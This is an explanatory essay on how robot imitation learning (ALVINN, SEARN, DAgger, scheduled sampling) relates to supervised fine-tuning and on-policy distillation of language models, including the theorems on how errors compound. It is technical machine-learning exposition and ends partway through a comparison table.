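# What decades of robot imitation learning teach about fine-tuning language models

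## How fine-tuning a language model resembles training a robot by demonstration

Imitation learning teaches a machine a task by having it copy recorded examples of someone doing the task well. The method appeals to roboticists because people can often demonstrate a skill they would not know how to program, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. Robots have learned this way since the 1980s. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use the same method and call it supervised fine-tuning. They take a model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on examples of good responses. Roboticists ran into the method's weaknesses long before these companies began using it, and one of the earliest cases involved a van at Carnegie Mellon University.

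### ALVINN

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a modified Chevrolet van. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs come close to the desired ones. ALVINN's first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1988), learned from 1,200 simulated road images. A program had computed the right steering direction for each image, so the network was not yet copying a person. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through the woods on campus. But the simulated roads took hours to generate, and a network trained on gentle curves failed at a sharp one.

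So Pomerleau replaced the simulator with a human driver, as reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990). The network received a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels. Those 960 numbers fed five intermediate units, which fed 30 output units, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, training moved the network's output for each image towards the person's steering direction at that moment. After five minutes of training, the van could drive itself at up to 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road that were not used in training.

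Pomerleau trained the network's 30 output units to produce a smooth hill of values around the driver's steering direction, rather than to activate a single unit. The target was 0.98 for the nearest units, then 0.80, 0.54, 0.29 and so on down. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau interpreted these values as a probability distribution over steering directions. A language model similarly produces a probability for every possible next word.

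When a network is trained to copy a good driver, who keeps to the middle of the road, every training image shows the road from there. The network makes small mistakes, and sooner or later they put the van half a metre to one side. The camera then captures a view that isn't in the training data, which has no examples of how to steer back. Pomerleau warned of this in 1988, before he had tried training a network to copy a person.

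He considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose but rejected the idea because swerving in traffic is dangerous. The network would also have learned to swerve off the road, unless someone switched learning off each time the driver did so and back on for the recovery. Instead, software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were elsewhere on the road. For each new image, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for.

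In his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau tested the trick on 100 metres of bicycle path. A network trained on the raw images alone soon drove off the right-hand side. One trained with the shifted images stayed on the path, on average 29 centimetres right of centre. A third, whose training also reused a stock of older images, averaged less than 3 centimetres from the centre. Pomerleau blamed the first network's failure on the long right turn at the end of the training drive, which had biased it towards turning right, so the comparison is not a clean test of missing recovery examples.

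### The terms, and what they become in text

In this example the driver is the *expert* and the network is the *learner*. A *policy* is the rule that chooses an *action* given the *state*, which is the policy's input. For ALVINN the state is the camera image, the action is a steering direction and the policy is the trained network. Some authors reserve "state" for the full condition of the world and call the policy's input an "observation". A *rollout* is one complete run of a policy acting on its own outputs, here one drive with the network steering. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of steps in the task. ALVINN processed 25 images a second, and its longest drives in 1990 covered half a mile. At 20 miles per hour that takes 90 seconds, so T was about 2,250 for those drives.

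*Behaviour cloning* means training a policy by ordinary supervised learning on recorded expert states and actions, with each state as the input and the expert's action as the label. Osa and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Bain and Sammut for the name. Supervised learning normally assumes that the inputs in use will resemble those in training. A policy that drives a van breaks this assumption because its actions determine what the camera shows next. *Covariate shift* is the resulting difference between the states in training and the states in use.

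Data is *on-policy* if it comes from the learner's own rollouts and *off-policy* if it comes from someone else's. The human driver's images were off-policy. Pomerleau shifted them in software to try to guess which states the learner would reach, without letting it drive there.

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The table below has separate columns for two uses of such a model. In one, the model writes a single response to a prompt. In the other, it works as an *agent*, which means it calls tools over many turns, for instance to search the web or run code, and reads the results.

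| Term | Robot (ALVINN) | Model writing one response | Model acting as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (the learner) | Network from image to steering | Language model | Language model |
| Expert | Human driver | Person or stronger model that wrote the example | Person or stronger model that carried out the recorded run |
| State | Current camera image | Prompt plus the tokens so far | Prompt plus all tool calls and outputs so far |
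| Action | Steering direction | Next token | One whole turn, such as a tool call |
| What follows an action | The van moves and the view changes | The token joins the text | A tool runs, may change files or data, and returns output |
| Horizon T | About 2,250 steering decisions in half a mile | Number of tokens in the response | Number of turns |
| Rollout | One drive without a human | One response by the model | One full attempt at the task |
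| Behaviour cloning | Training on the driver's images and steering | Supervised fine-tuning on example responses | Supervised fine-tuning on recorded runs |
| Covariate shift | Road seen from off-centre | The model's own earlier mistake in the text | Error messages or broken files that no recorded run contained |
| Off-policy data | Images from the human's driving | Responses by someone else | Runs by someone else |
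| On-policy data | Images from the network's driving | The model's own responses | The model's own attempts |

The two right-hand columns mostly follow *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which treats a response as a chain of tokens, each appended to the text, and an agent's turn as a single action. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on software-engineering agents, likewise defines the state as the prompt plus the history of tool calls and outputs. In *Agent-R1*, the software around the model can summarise or drop parts of the history between turns, so the state may not include all of it.

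*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead treats an entire response as one action, which gives ordinary question-answering a horizon of 1. This is convenient when someone grades only the finished answer. But a one-step task has no later steps for an early mistake to spoil, so the van's problem cannot arise under this definition. Studying whether errors build up within a response requires counting each token as a step.

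### How language models learn

Nearly all of a language model's training uses next-token prediction. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that did. Developers first do this on enormous collections of text, largely from the web, in a stage called pre-training. Zhang and colleagues class even this stage as behaviour cloning, which would make the experts everyone who wrote that text, whatever its quality.

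The measure of error is the *log loss*: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded token. A token with probability 0.9 costs about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 costs about 4.6, so the penalty is heavy where the model had all but ruled out what the expert did. For a recorded run with states s₁ to s_T and actions a₁ to a_T, the loss of a policy π is the sum over all the steps:

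L(π) = − [ log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(a_T | s_T) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The formula is the same whether the actions are tokens or turns of a steering wheel. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses this loss for imitation in general and reports experiments on simulated walking, an Atari game and text generation.

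Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a much smaller, hand-picked set of prompts and responses. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as the usual first step after pre-training, often followed by reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly links it to robotics, describing it as imitation of an expert and closely related to behaviour cloning, for which it cites Pomerleau's 1991 paper. Fine-tuning is useful to practitioners because the model learns the form of a task, such as the exact command format a tool requires. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training after pre-training, notes that a model trained to imitate can at best become as good as its demonstrator.

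*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrations. The model produces its own attempts, a person, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The data is on-policy, but a score doesn't show the model a better answer. The model must also succeed sometimes to learn this way, which is one reason developers tend to fine-tune on demonstrations first. When it does sometimes succeed, the gains can be large. Cheng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on simulated household tasks. With the best of their training methods, its success rate in rooms that also occur in the training tasks rose from 7% to 81%.

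In *distillation* the expert is another model, called the teacher, and the learner is called the student. The simplest kind is behaviour cloning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, describes developers fine-tuning a weaker model on correct runs from a powerful one, because expert runs by people are slow and expensive to collect. *Aviary* (2024), which introduces a set of scientific tasks for language agents, began with this method, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could not complete any of the tasks by itself. The model then made its own attempts and was fine-tuned on the good ones. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the response and the teacher scores or corrects every token.

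### Three views of what goes wrong

Researchers disagree about how much of the van's trouble carries over to text, and their positions come down to three.

According to the first view, the problem is general. A small mistake puts the learner in an unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another, and it drifts further from anything the expert showed. In the worst case, total error grows with the square of the number of steps. The remedy is to train on the states the learner itself reaches, with the expert's corrections, as the DAgger algorithm does. Language models seem vulnerable to the same problem. *RASFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning for reasoning, points out that an expert's worked solution is only one possible path, while the model in use follows its own. For example, a model that drops a minus sign in the third line of a proof has to continue from text that no expert wrote.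 If this view is right, long outputs should fail disproportionately often, and corrections on the model's own attempts should improve it more than a similar number of new demonstrations.

The second view is that copying is usually enough for text. Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning with log loss can avoid the squared growth when the expert is deterministic (it always does the same thing in the same state) and one set of weights serves every step, as in a language model. They also showed that no method of consulting the expert during rollouts can do better in general under those conditions. They assume that the learner can in principle represent the expert's policy exactly, and they expect interactive correction to have practical benefits that their theory is too coarse to capture. Still, on this view, a developer with a disappointing model should first try more and better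 demonstrations.

The third view attributes the failure to what the learner can see, or to which cues it associates with the expert's actions. Pomerleau encountered this too when he trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The van drove well in that direction, but on the way back it swerved from one side of the road to the other. When he inspected the weights, he found only weak detectors for the road itself. The network had been steering largely by the ditch, which was on the left during the return trip.

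Agents have a version of the same problem. *ProgAgent* (2026), a paper on tool use, describes the full state of an agent's task as including databases and files, while the model receives only what its tools return. An expert who already knows what is in a file can write a demonstration that never opens it, and a model that copies the demonstration learns to act on contents it has not read. More demonstrations of the same kind do not fix this. Extra hours on the dirt road in the same direction would not have fixed the van's problem either, because the ditch would have been on the right in every new image.

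## How the ideas passed between robotics and language research

Pomerleau's shifted camera images were an early attempt to train a learner on the states its own mistakes would lead to. DAgger, the best-known later method, also came from Carnegie Mellon, in 2011, but it drew heavily on research into labelling sentences. Language researchers later found that neural networks, too, were not being trained on the states their own mistakes led to. They called this problem exposure bias and tried a remedy that did not use an expert.

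### SEARN and DAgger

In the 2000s, much of language processing was *structured prediction*, which means producing an output whose parts depend on each other, such as a part of speech for every word in a sentence. One common approach trained a classifier to choose the labels one at a time, with the previous labels among its inputs. Those previous labels were correct during training, but in use they were the classifier's own guesses. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, identified this mismatch as the essential problem with such models.

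They also printed a theorem by Matti Kääriäinen, who had presented it at a workshop in 2006. Suppose a classifier assigns T yes-or-no labels in a row and errs with probability ε when the previous label it sees is correct. There are tasks in which the expected number of wrong labels is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / 4ε + 1/2

For an error rate of 1% and 100 labels, this comes to about 29 wrong labels, rather than the 1 that one might expect. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) cite the same result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAgger, to show that a copier's errors can grow with the square of the horizon. One of their two examples of compounding error therefore comes from sequence labelling rather than robotics.

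The remedy that Daumé and his co-authors proposed was SEARN, short for "search and learn". It works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that looks up the correct labels in the training data.
2. Run the current policy on every training sentence and record the states it passes through.
3. In each state, try every possible label, let the current policy finish the sentence, and measure the damage. The cost of a label is how much worse the result is than with the best label.
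4. Train a classifier to choose low-cost labels in those states.
5. Mix the two: at each decision, use the new classifier with probability β and the old policy otherwise. Repeat from step 2 until the look-up policy hardly matters, then remove it.

The learner gradually takes over from the expert, so later rounds contain more states that result from its own mistakes. Daumé and colleagues had themselves taken the word "policy" from reinforcement learning, and their main proof largely follows one that Kakade and Langford published in 2002 for a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Langford co-wrote both papers.

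SEARN's guarantee was much better than Kääriäinen's worst case, with total error growing only slightly faster than T. But the version in the proof needs 2T³ ln T rounds of training, or about 48,000 for a 20-word sentence. The authors considered this pessimistic and in practice chose β by checking performance on held-out data. Step 3 is also harder for a robot. A program can return to the same half-labelled sentence and try another label, but Osa and colleagues point out that returning to an earlier state is often infeasible in the physical world.

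DAgger still trains on the states the learner itself reaches, but it asks the expert only for the right action in each one, and it produces a single policy instead of a random mixture. Ross and colleagues wrote that they were following Daumé and his co-authors in treating structured prediction as a "degenerate" kind of imitation learning, in which the environment only passes earlier predictions on as inputs. That description also fits a language model writing a response.

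The DAgger paper tested the method on two video games and then on a language-processing benchmark that had also been used to test SEARN. The task was to read about 6,600 handwritten words letter by letter, given the image of each letter and the learner's guess for the previous letter. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of the characters right. Training with the correct previous letter, which is behaviour cloning, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. SEARN at its best setting did about as well as DAgger. The gain is modest, but only a small part of the input depended on the learner's earlier guesses.

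This benchmark also needed no expert to label the states the learner reached. The third letter of a word is the same whatever the learner guessed for the second, so the recorded word already contains the right label for every state the learner can reach. When a model generates text, the right next word usually depends on the words it has already chosen, and this difference matters for what language researchers tried next.

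Ideas kept moving in both directions. DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad, but when driving beside a cliff, some mistakes are much worse than others. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, therefore took into account how bad each action was, as SEARN had, but measured this by letting the expert finish the task after each trial action. They showed that SEARN can be seen as a special case of their method, and remarked that imitation learning had "perhaps surprisingly" become central to parsing and language understanding. By 2018, according to Osa and colleagues, fast implementations of SEARN's approach to structured prediction were using DAgger and its relatives.

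### A parser that learns from its own mistakes

*A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing* (Goldberg and Nivre, 2012) applied the idea to grammar. A dependency parser links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. The paper's parser reads from left to right and has four kinds of action, such as moving on to the next word or drawing a link, and it can never remove a link. The expert is an *oracle*, a program that works out the right action from the correct tree. Earlier oracles were static, meaning that they produced one fixed sequence of actions per sentence, which was a reliable guide only while the parser had followed it exactly.

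Goldberg and Nivre's example is the sentence "He wrote her a letter." The parser should link "her" to "wrote". Suppose it moves on without doing so and can no longer make that link. If it then follows the static oracle, it also loses the links for "letter" and the full stop, so the final tree lacks three correct links.

A *dynamic oracle* counts how many correct links each possible action would rule out, and it allows any action that rules out none. Here it allows the parser to link "her" to "letter", as though the phrase were "her letter". This link is wrong, but the parser can no longer give "her" its correct link, and adding the wrong one lets it then link "letter" to "wrote". The final tree lacks only one correct link. Because no correct parse of the sentence contains this action, the oracle had to compute it from the parser's current state.

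From the third pass through the training data, the parser followed its own choice 90% of the time, even when it was wrong, while the oracle supplied the training labels. On a standard test set of *Wall Street Journal* text, the share of words with the correct link and label rose from 87.69% to 88.72%. A second parser trained with the same oracle but following only optimal actions scored 87.83%, so nearly all of the improvement came from practice on mistakes. The average gain over ten languages was 1.5 points, although Hungarian and Turkish hardly changed.

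The paper described its method as "a stochastic approximation of the DAgger algorithm", and DAgger as heavily inspired by SEARN. So within three years the idea had moved from language processing to robotics and back. Goldberg and Nivre (2013), in *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles*, extended dynamic oracles to three parsing systems.

### Scheduled sampling

An oracle of this kind needs a rule for the best action in any state. Grammar with a known correct tree has such a rule. Writing a caption for a photograph does not, and by 2015 neural networks were writing captions. They learned by next-token prediction, always with the correct preceding words as input. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, worried that an early mistake would take such a network somewhere it had never been in training.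 Their remedy changes the training procedure in a few steps:

1. The network predicts the first word, and training raises the probability of the first word in the recorded caption.
2. A random draw decides which word joins the text. With probability ε it is the recorded word, and otherwise it is a word that the network itself has produced.
3. The network predicts the next word from the resulting text. Training raises the probability of the next word in the *recorded* caption.
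4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the caption ends.
5. Over the course of training, ε falls from near 1 towards 0, because an untrained network would produce mostly nonsense.

A network trained with scheduled sampling won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. The method raised the network's score from 28.8 to 30.6 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human-written captions. Inserting random words from the whole vocabulary gave 29.2, so part of the benefit came from noise of any kind. A network that received only its own words throughout training scored just 11.2.

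The problem is in step 3, which can train the network to repeat a word. Take the sentence "The old man fed the ducks." The network has written "The", and training raises the probability of "old". The random draw then selects the network's own word, "man", so the text becomes "The man", which is a good beginning. But the third recorded word is also "man", so training raises the probability of writing "The man man". If the next draw selects the recorded word, the text becomes "The man man", and the network is then trained to write "fed" after it.

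With DAgger, the expert would read "The man" and supply the next word, perhaps "fed". Scheduled sampling also puts the learner in a state that the learner produced, but it doesn't consult an expert there and instead uses the label for a different state. This contrast is an inference from the two published procedures, but Bengio and colleagues knew of an alternative, since they cite Goldberg and Nivre's dynamic oracle and describe it as adapting the targets to the model's decisions.

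Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, worked out what the fixed targets do in the limit of unlimited data. He considered sequences of two words. Let P be the distribution of the real data and Q the model's, and let KL(A ‖ B) measure how far distribution B is from A, with zero meaning that they are identical. Scheduled sampling then minimises

KL(P₁ ‖ Q₁) + ε · E[KL(P₂|z ‖ Q₂|z)] + (1 − ε) · E[KL(P₂ ‖ Q₂|z)]

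The subscripts stand for the first and second words, z is the first word given to the model, and E is an average over z. In the middle term, z comes from the data, and the model learns which second words follow it. In the last term, the model generates z, and the target is P₂, the overall frequency of second words, because the recorded second word does not depend on z.

Suppose a model is trained with scheduled sampling on data that is half "good morning" and half "thank you", where ε is the probability that the model is given the true previous word instead of one it sampled itself. With ε at 0, the model that scores best follows "good" with "morning" half of the time and "you" the other half. With ε held at 0.5, the best model still follows "good" with "you" a quarter of the time. More data does not help. Ordinary next-token prediction, by contrast, recovers the true distribution given enough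 data and a flexible enough model.

Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards memorising which words are common at each position and ignoring the words that came before. He granted that such a model may recover better from its mistakes, since they have less effect on what it writes next. He guessed that the method had still won the captioning prize because training stopped before the model reached this bad solution.

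Two other experiments by Bengio and colleagues fit his analysis. In speech recognition, the network labelled short slices of audio. A network that received only its own labels in training got 35.8% of slices wrong, compared with 46.0% for ordinary training and 34.5% for the best version of scheduled sampling. In a parsing task, where the network wrote out a tree as a string of symbols, training only on its own output often led to invalid trees. A plausible reason for the difference is that the correct label for a slice of audio, as with the handwritten letters, stays the same whatever the network wrote earlier, while the next symbol of a tree, like the next word of a caption, depends on what is already there. Bengio and colleagues instead suggest that the ordinary speech network relied too much on the preceding labels and too little on the sound. Both explanations may be right.

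### One problem with two names

Roboticists came to call the mismatch between training and use *covariate shift*, a term from statistics. Language researchers came to call it *exposure bias*, a name that comes from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues. A diagram in that paper shows the correct sentence as a line with other words branching off it. A model with exposure bias has encountered those branches only one word deep, because training always returns it to the correct sentence.

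The language researchers who gave the problem its second name knew about the earlier work. Ranzato and colleagues included Data as Demonstrator (DAD) in their comparisons, a method that Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell had developed by extending DAgger to time-series prediction. Bengio and colleagues also cite SEARN, DAgger and Data as Demonstrator, and say that researchers had already noticed the mismatch, particularly in control and reinforcement learning. But they describe SEARN, published six years earlier, as a proposal from reinforcement learning, in contrast to their own supervised setting, when it was designed for supervised problems in language processing.

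We can only infer why the two fields kept separate names, but differences in their data may be part of the reason. Roboticists can usually consult an expert again, so they naturally think about which states to ask about. Captioning and translation researchers had a fixed collection of text and nobody to ask how a strange half-sentence should continue. They could change what the model saw in training, hence the term "exposure", or score the finished text, as Ranzato and colleagues did with reinforcement learning.

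The separation seems to have held back theory more than methods. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reviewed the debate in language research and found that some papers confirmed the importance of exposure bias and others questioned it. They reported that the papers proposing remedies had neither defined the problem precisely nor shown that their better results came from reducing it. Arora and colleagues turned to imitation learning and showed that *teacher forcing*, the old name in neural-network research for training on correct preceding text, is the same as behaviour cloning with a particular loss. This let them use the bounds Ross and Bagnell had published in 2010 on how fast a copier's errors accumulate. Kääriäinen's theorem had been available even longer, in a 2009 paper about language processing.

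Vocabulary seems a weaker explanation for scheduled sampling, because its inventors knew about methods that relabel the learner's states. For captions, they had no practical way to get expert labels millions of times for any text a network might produce.

### From WebGPT to on-policy distillation

The term "behavior cloning", which roboticists use for copying demonstrations, entered language-model training when the models began to take actions. In December 2021 OpenAI published *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, about a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by using a text-based web browser. The company recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people doing the task. At each step the model received a written summary of the browser's state and issued a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. The paper calls supervised training on these recordings "behavior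 cloning". The term suits the task because following a link is more obviously an action than producing the next word of a sentence.

People may also have brought the term from robotics to language research. John Schulman, the last-listed author of *WebGPT*, had worked on teaching robots by demonstration as a doctoral student of Pieter Abbeel, a co-author of Osa's survey. This connection is only a guess, and the term could also have come from reinforcement learning, where it was common by 2021 and where several of OpenAI's researchers had worked.

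Larger language models provided the missing expert, because they can give next-token probabilities after any text, including text that no person would write. Given "The man", a good teacher model puts a high probability on words such as "fed" and a very low one on a second "man". *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2020) used such teachers to train small translation and summarisation systems with a method modelled on DAgger.

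Two methods from 2023, GKD (Generalized Knowledge Distillation) and MiniLLM, brought the approach to large language models. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) explain that GKD's teacher gives its distribution over the whole vocabulary at every token of the student's response, and training narrows the gap between that distribution and the student's. In the terms used for scheduled sampling, the teacher supplies a new target for every state the student reaches. The GKD paper cites the DAgger paper and presents distillation as imitation learning with an expert the learner can consult. It calls the approach on-policy distillation. "On-policy" is a reinforcement-learning term, and Osa and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Laskey and others with first applying it to imitation.

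MiniLLM revived another idea from 2015. Huszár had argued that a model meant to generate text should minimise KL(Q ‖ P) instead of the usual KL(P ‖ Q). This penalises the model for producing text that is unlikely in the real data, but the model then ignores some of the variety in that data. He considered the measure impractical because it requires the probability under P of whatever the model writes, which a finite collection of text cannot supply. If P is a teacher model, one can compute that probability. According to Robert and Qader, MiniLLM popularised this *reverse KL* for large language models. The resemblance alone does not show whether Huszár's argument influenced MiniLLM.

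DAgger's name became more prominent again in 2025. In October Thinking Machines Lab, a company Schulman had co-founded, published *On-Policy Distillation*, a widely read article that lists DAgger among its inspirations. In December *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, by Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, used the robotics names for both the problem (covariate shift) and the remedy (DAgger). In their method, an expert takes over from a language agent partway through a task.

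Robotics and language researchers still use different vocabularies. Robert and Qader's review, which covers work up to August 2026, begins its genealogy of these training methods with supervised fine-tuning and calls the drift away from correct text "exposure bias". It traces the practice of giving the teacher extra information to a theory that Vapnik and Vashist introduced in 2009, the same year that SEARN appeared in print.

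## The view that errors compound unless the learner trains on its own mistakes

Bagnell (2015), a co-author of the DAgger paper, illustrated this view in *An Invitation to Imitation* by pointing out that nobody learns to drive just by sitting in the passenger seat. The learner has to try, and someone has to correct its attempts. The case for DAgger rests on two theorems. The first sets a limit on how much worse than the expert a behaviour-cloned policy can be, which grows with the square of the horizon. The second sets a much lower limit for a learner that makes few mistakes in the states it reaches itself.

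In both theorems, each step of a task has a cost between 0 and 1. For ALVINN's van, the cost could be 0 on the road and 1 off it. J(π) is the average total cost of running a policy π for T steps, and π* is the expert's policy. The learner sees only what the expert did, never the costs, and the theorems hold for any costs between 0 and 1.

### Why errors can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose that a behaviour-cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its total cost can then exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of the horizon:

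J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If each mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be at most Tε. The other factor of T comes from what happens after a mistake. The reasoning is easiest to follow for an expert that always does the same thing in the same state:

1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is therefore in states that the expert visits, where its error rate is known.
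2. The chances of making the first mistake at step 1, step 2 and so on add up to at most Tε.
3. After the first mistake, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, and its error rate there could be anything. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which comes to at most T.
4. Multiplying the two gives T²ε.

The total also depends on when the mistakes happen. If an error is equally likely at every step, mistakes near the end affect few remaining steps, and the total is about half as large. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) derive εT(T − 1)/2 for this case in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, their notes on a lecture by Bagnell.

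The bound is tight, meaning that some tasks reach it. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a task called Cliff, in which one wrong action sends the learner over an edge and it loses 1 point per step from then on. Suppose the learner takes that action at the first step with probability εT and copies the expert perfectly everywhere else. Its error rate, averaged over the T steps, is only ε, but it loses T points whenever it falls, so its average loss is T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, it goes over the edge in one run out of ten and loses 10 points on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake lost a point only at the step where it happened.

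### Kääriäinen's example

A cliff is an extreme case, but errors can also build up in a task where every mistake is reversible. A short calculation gives Kääriäinen's sequence-labelling result of 29 wrong labels instead of 1.

A program might record whether a lamp is on by reading the previous entry and a blurry picture of someone's hand near the switch at each step. Suppose that 1% of the time, it misjudges whether the person pressed the switch. In training, the previous entry is always correct, so a misjudgement produces only one wrong entry. In use, the program reads its own previous entry, so after a misjudgement the record stays wrong, even if the program reads the following pictures correctly, until a second misjudgement flips it back.

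Let p_t be the probability that entry t is wrong. That happens if the previous entry was wrong and the program made no new slip, or if the previous entry was right and it did slip:

p_t = p_{t−1}(1 − ε) + (1 − p_{t−1})ε

If the record starts out correct, this gives p_t = [1 − (1 − 2ε)^t]/2. With ε at 0.01, the chance of a wrong entry is 9% at step 10, 32% at step 50 and 43% at step 100. It approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. Summing p_t over all T steps gives Kääriäinen's formula, and an expected 28.7 wrong entries for 100 steps.

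The total number of mistakes grows most nearly with the square of the number of steps when slips are rare. With an error rate of 0.01%, the program makes about 0.5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 2 in 200, so doubling the length quadruples the total. Ross and colleagues correctly describe the total as growing in proportion to T²ε when ε is small. Daumé and colleagues wrote that the formula is roughly T/2 for small ε or large T, but this is true only if εT is large.

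### DAgger line by line

DAgger's remedy is to collect the expert's advice in the states that follow the learner's mistakes. Ross and colleagues set out the algorithm as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the mixed policy π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each step, the expert chooses the action with probability β_i, and otherwise the learner does.
3. Run the mixed policy on the task and record every state it visits.
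4. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states. The states, paired with these answers, form the dataset D_i.
5. Add D_i to D.
6. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, on all of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for N rounds. Then return the policy that does best in a validation test.

The mixing weight β is usually 1 in the first round, so the expert chooses every action and the first policy is trained by plain behaviour cloning. After that, β can drop straight to 0, which leaves the learner in full control, or shrink gradually, to 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. Shrinking it gradually helps when the early policies are bad, because they visit states that a better policy would never reach, and the expert's answers there are mostly wasted. The theory only requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero.

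In step 4 the expert's answer goes into the dataset but doesn't affect the run. If the learner is steering the van towards a ditch, the expert's "turn left" is recorded but the van stays on course. The learner's own behaviour therefore produces the next state too.

The dataset keeps the examples from every round. Bagnell explains that this prevents the policy from forgetting situations it has already learned to handle. It also stabilizes training. By round 20, the new examples are only about a twentieth of the total, so each new policy tends to differ little from the last and to visit similar states.

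Ross and his co-authors turned this into a theorem using *online learning*, the study of algorithms that repeatedly choose a policy and then receive a loss, with a loss function that may change every round. Such an algorithm has *no regret* if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all past data has this property for certain losses, such as the regularised squared error of a linear controller. Therefore, at least one of DAgger's policies does about as well on the states it reaches itself as the best single policy does on all the collected data.

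The proof does not cover neural networks, because it requires the loss to be strongly convex, and theirs is not. Bagnell acknowledges that formal results exist only for simpler learners, but reports that the approach also works remarkably well for more complex ones.

### Swapping the learner for the expert

The second theorem uses the learner's error rate on *its own* states. Call this ε as well, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then:

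J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof compares a series of runs in which the learner starts the task and the expert finishes it. In the first run the expert does everything. In the second the learner takes one step before the expert takes over, in the third it takes two, and in the last the learner does everything.

Take two neighbouring runs, in which the expert takes over before step t and after step t. They are the same up to that point, and the expert finishes both. The only difference is who acts at step t, in a state that the learner has reached by itself. If the learner does what the expert would do there, the two runs cost the same on average. If it does something else, which happens with probability ε_t, the second run costs at most u more. So the average costs of neighbouring runs differ by at most uε_t. Getting from the expert's run to the learner's takes T such swaps, so the total difference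 is at most

u(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = uTε

The first proof needed a worst-case assumption about what follows a mistake, because nothing was known about the learner's behaviour in unfamiliar states. Here the error rate already counts mistakes in those states. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error of the best single policy on the data from all N rounds.

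The ε in this bound therefore differs from the ε in T²ε and is not guaranteed to be small. According to Bagnell, either the learner finds a policy that matches the expert with only about Tε errors, or the supervised learning problem becomes too hard to solve. The lamp is an example of the second case. If people press the switch about half of the time, nothing in the program's input shows whether its previous entry was wrong. Even if an expert labeled every state the program reached, the program couldn't learn when to correct itself. An occasional clear view of the lamp would solve the problem.

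### When mistakes cannot be undone

The number u measures how recoverable a mistake is. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a wide, flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. Both might misstep equally often, but a misstep that does almost no harm on the field can be fatal on the ridge.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1% on the relevant states, the two theorems give these limits on the extra cost:

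| Training and task | Limit on extra cost |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, any task | 10 |
| Few errors on the learner's own states, u = 3 | 0.3 |
| Few errors on the learner's own states, u = 100 | 10 |

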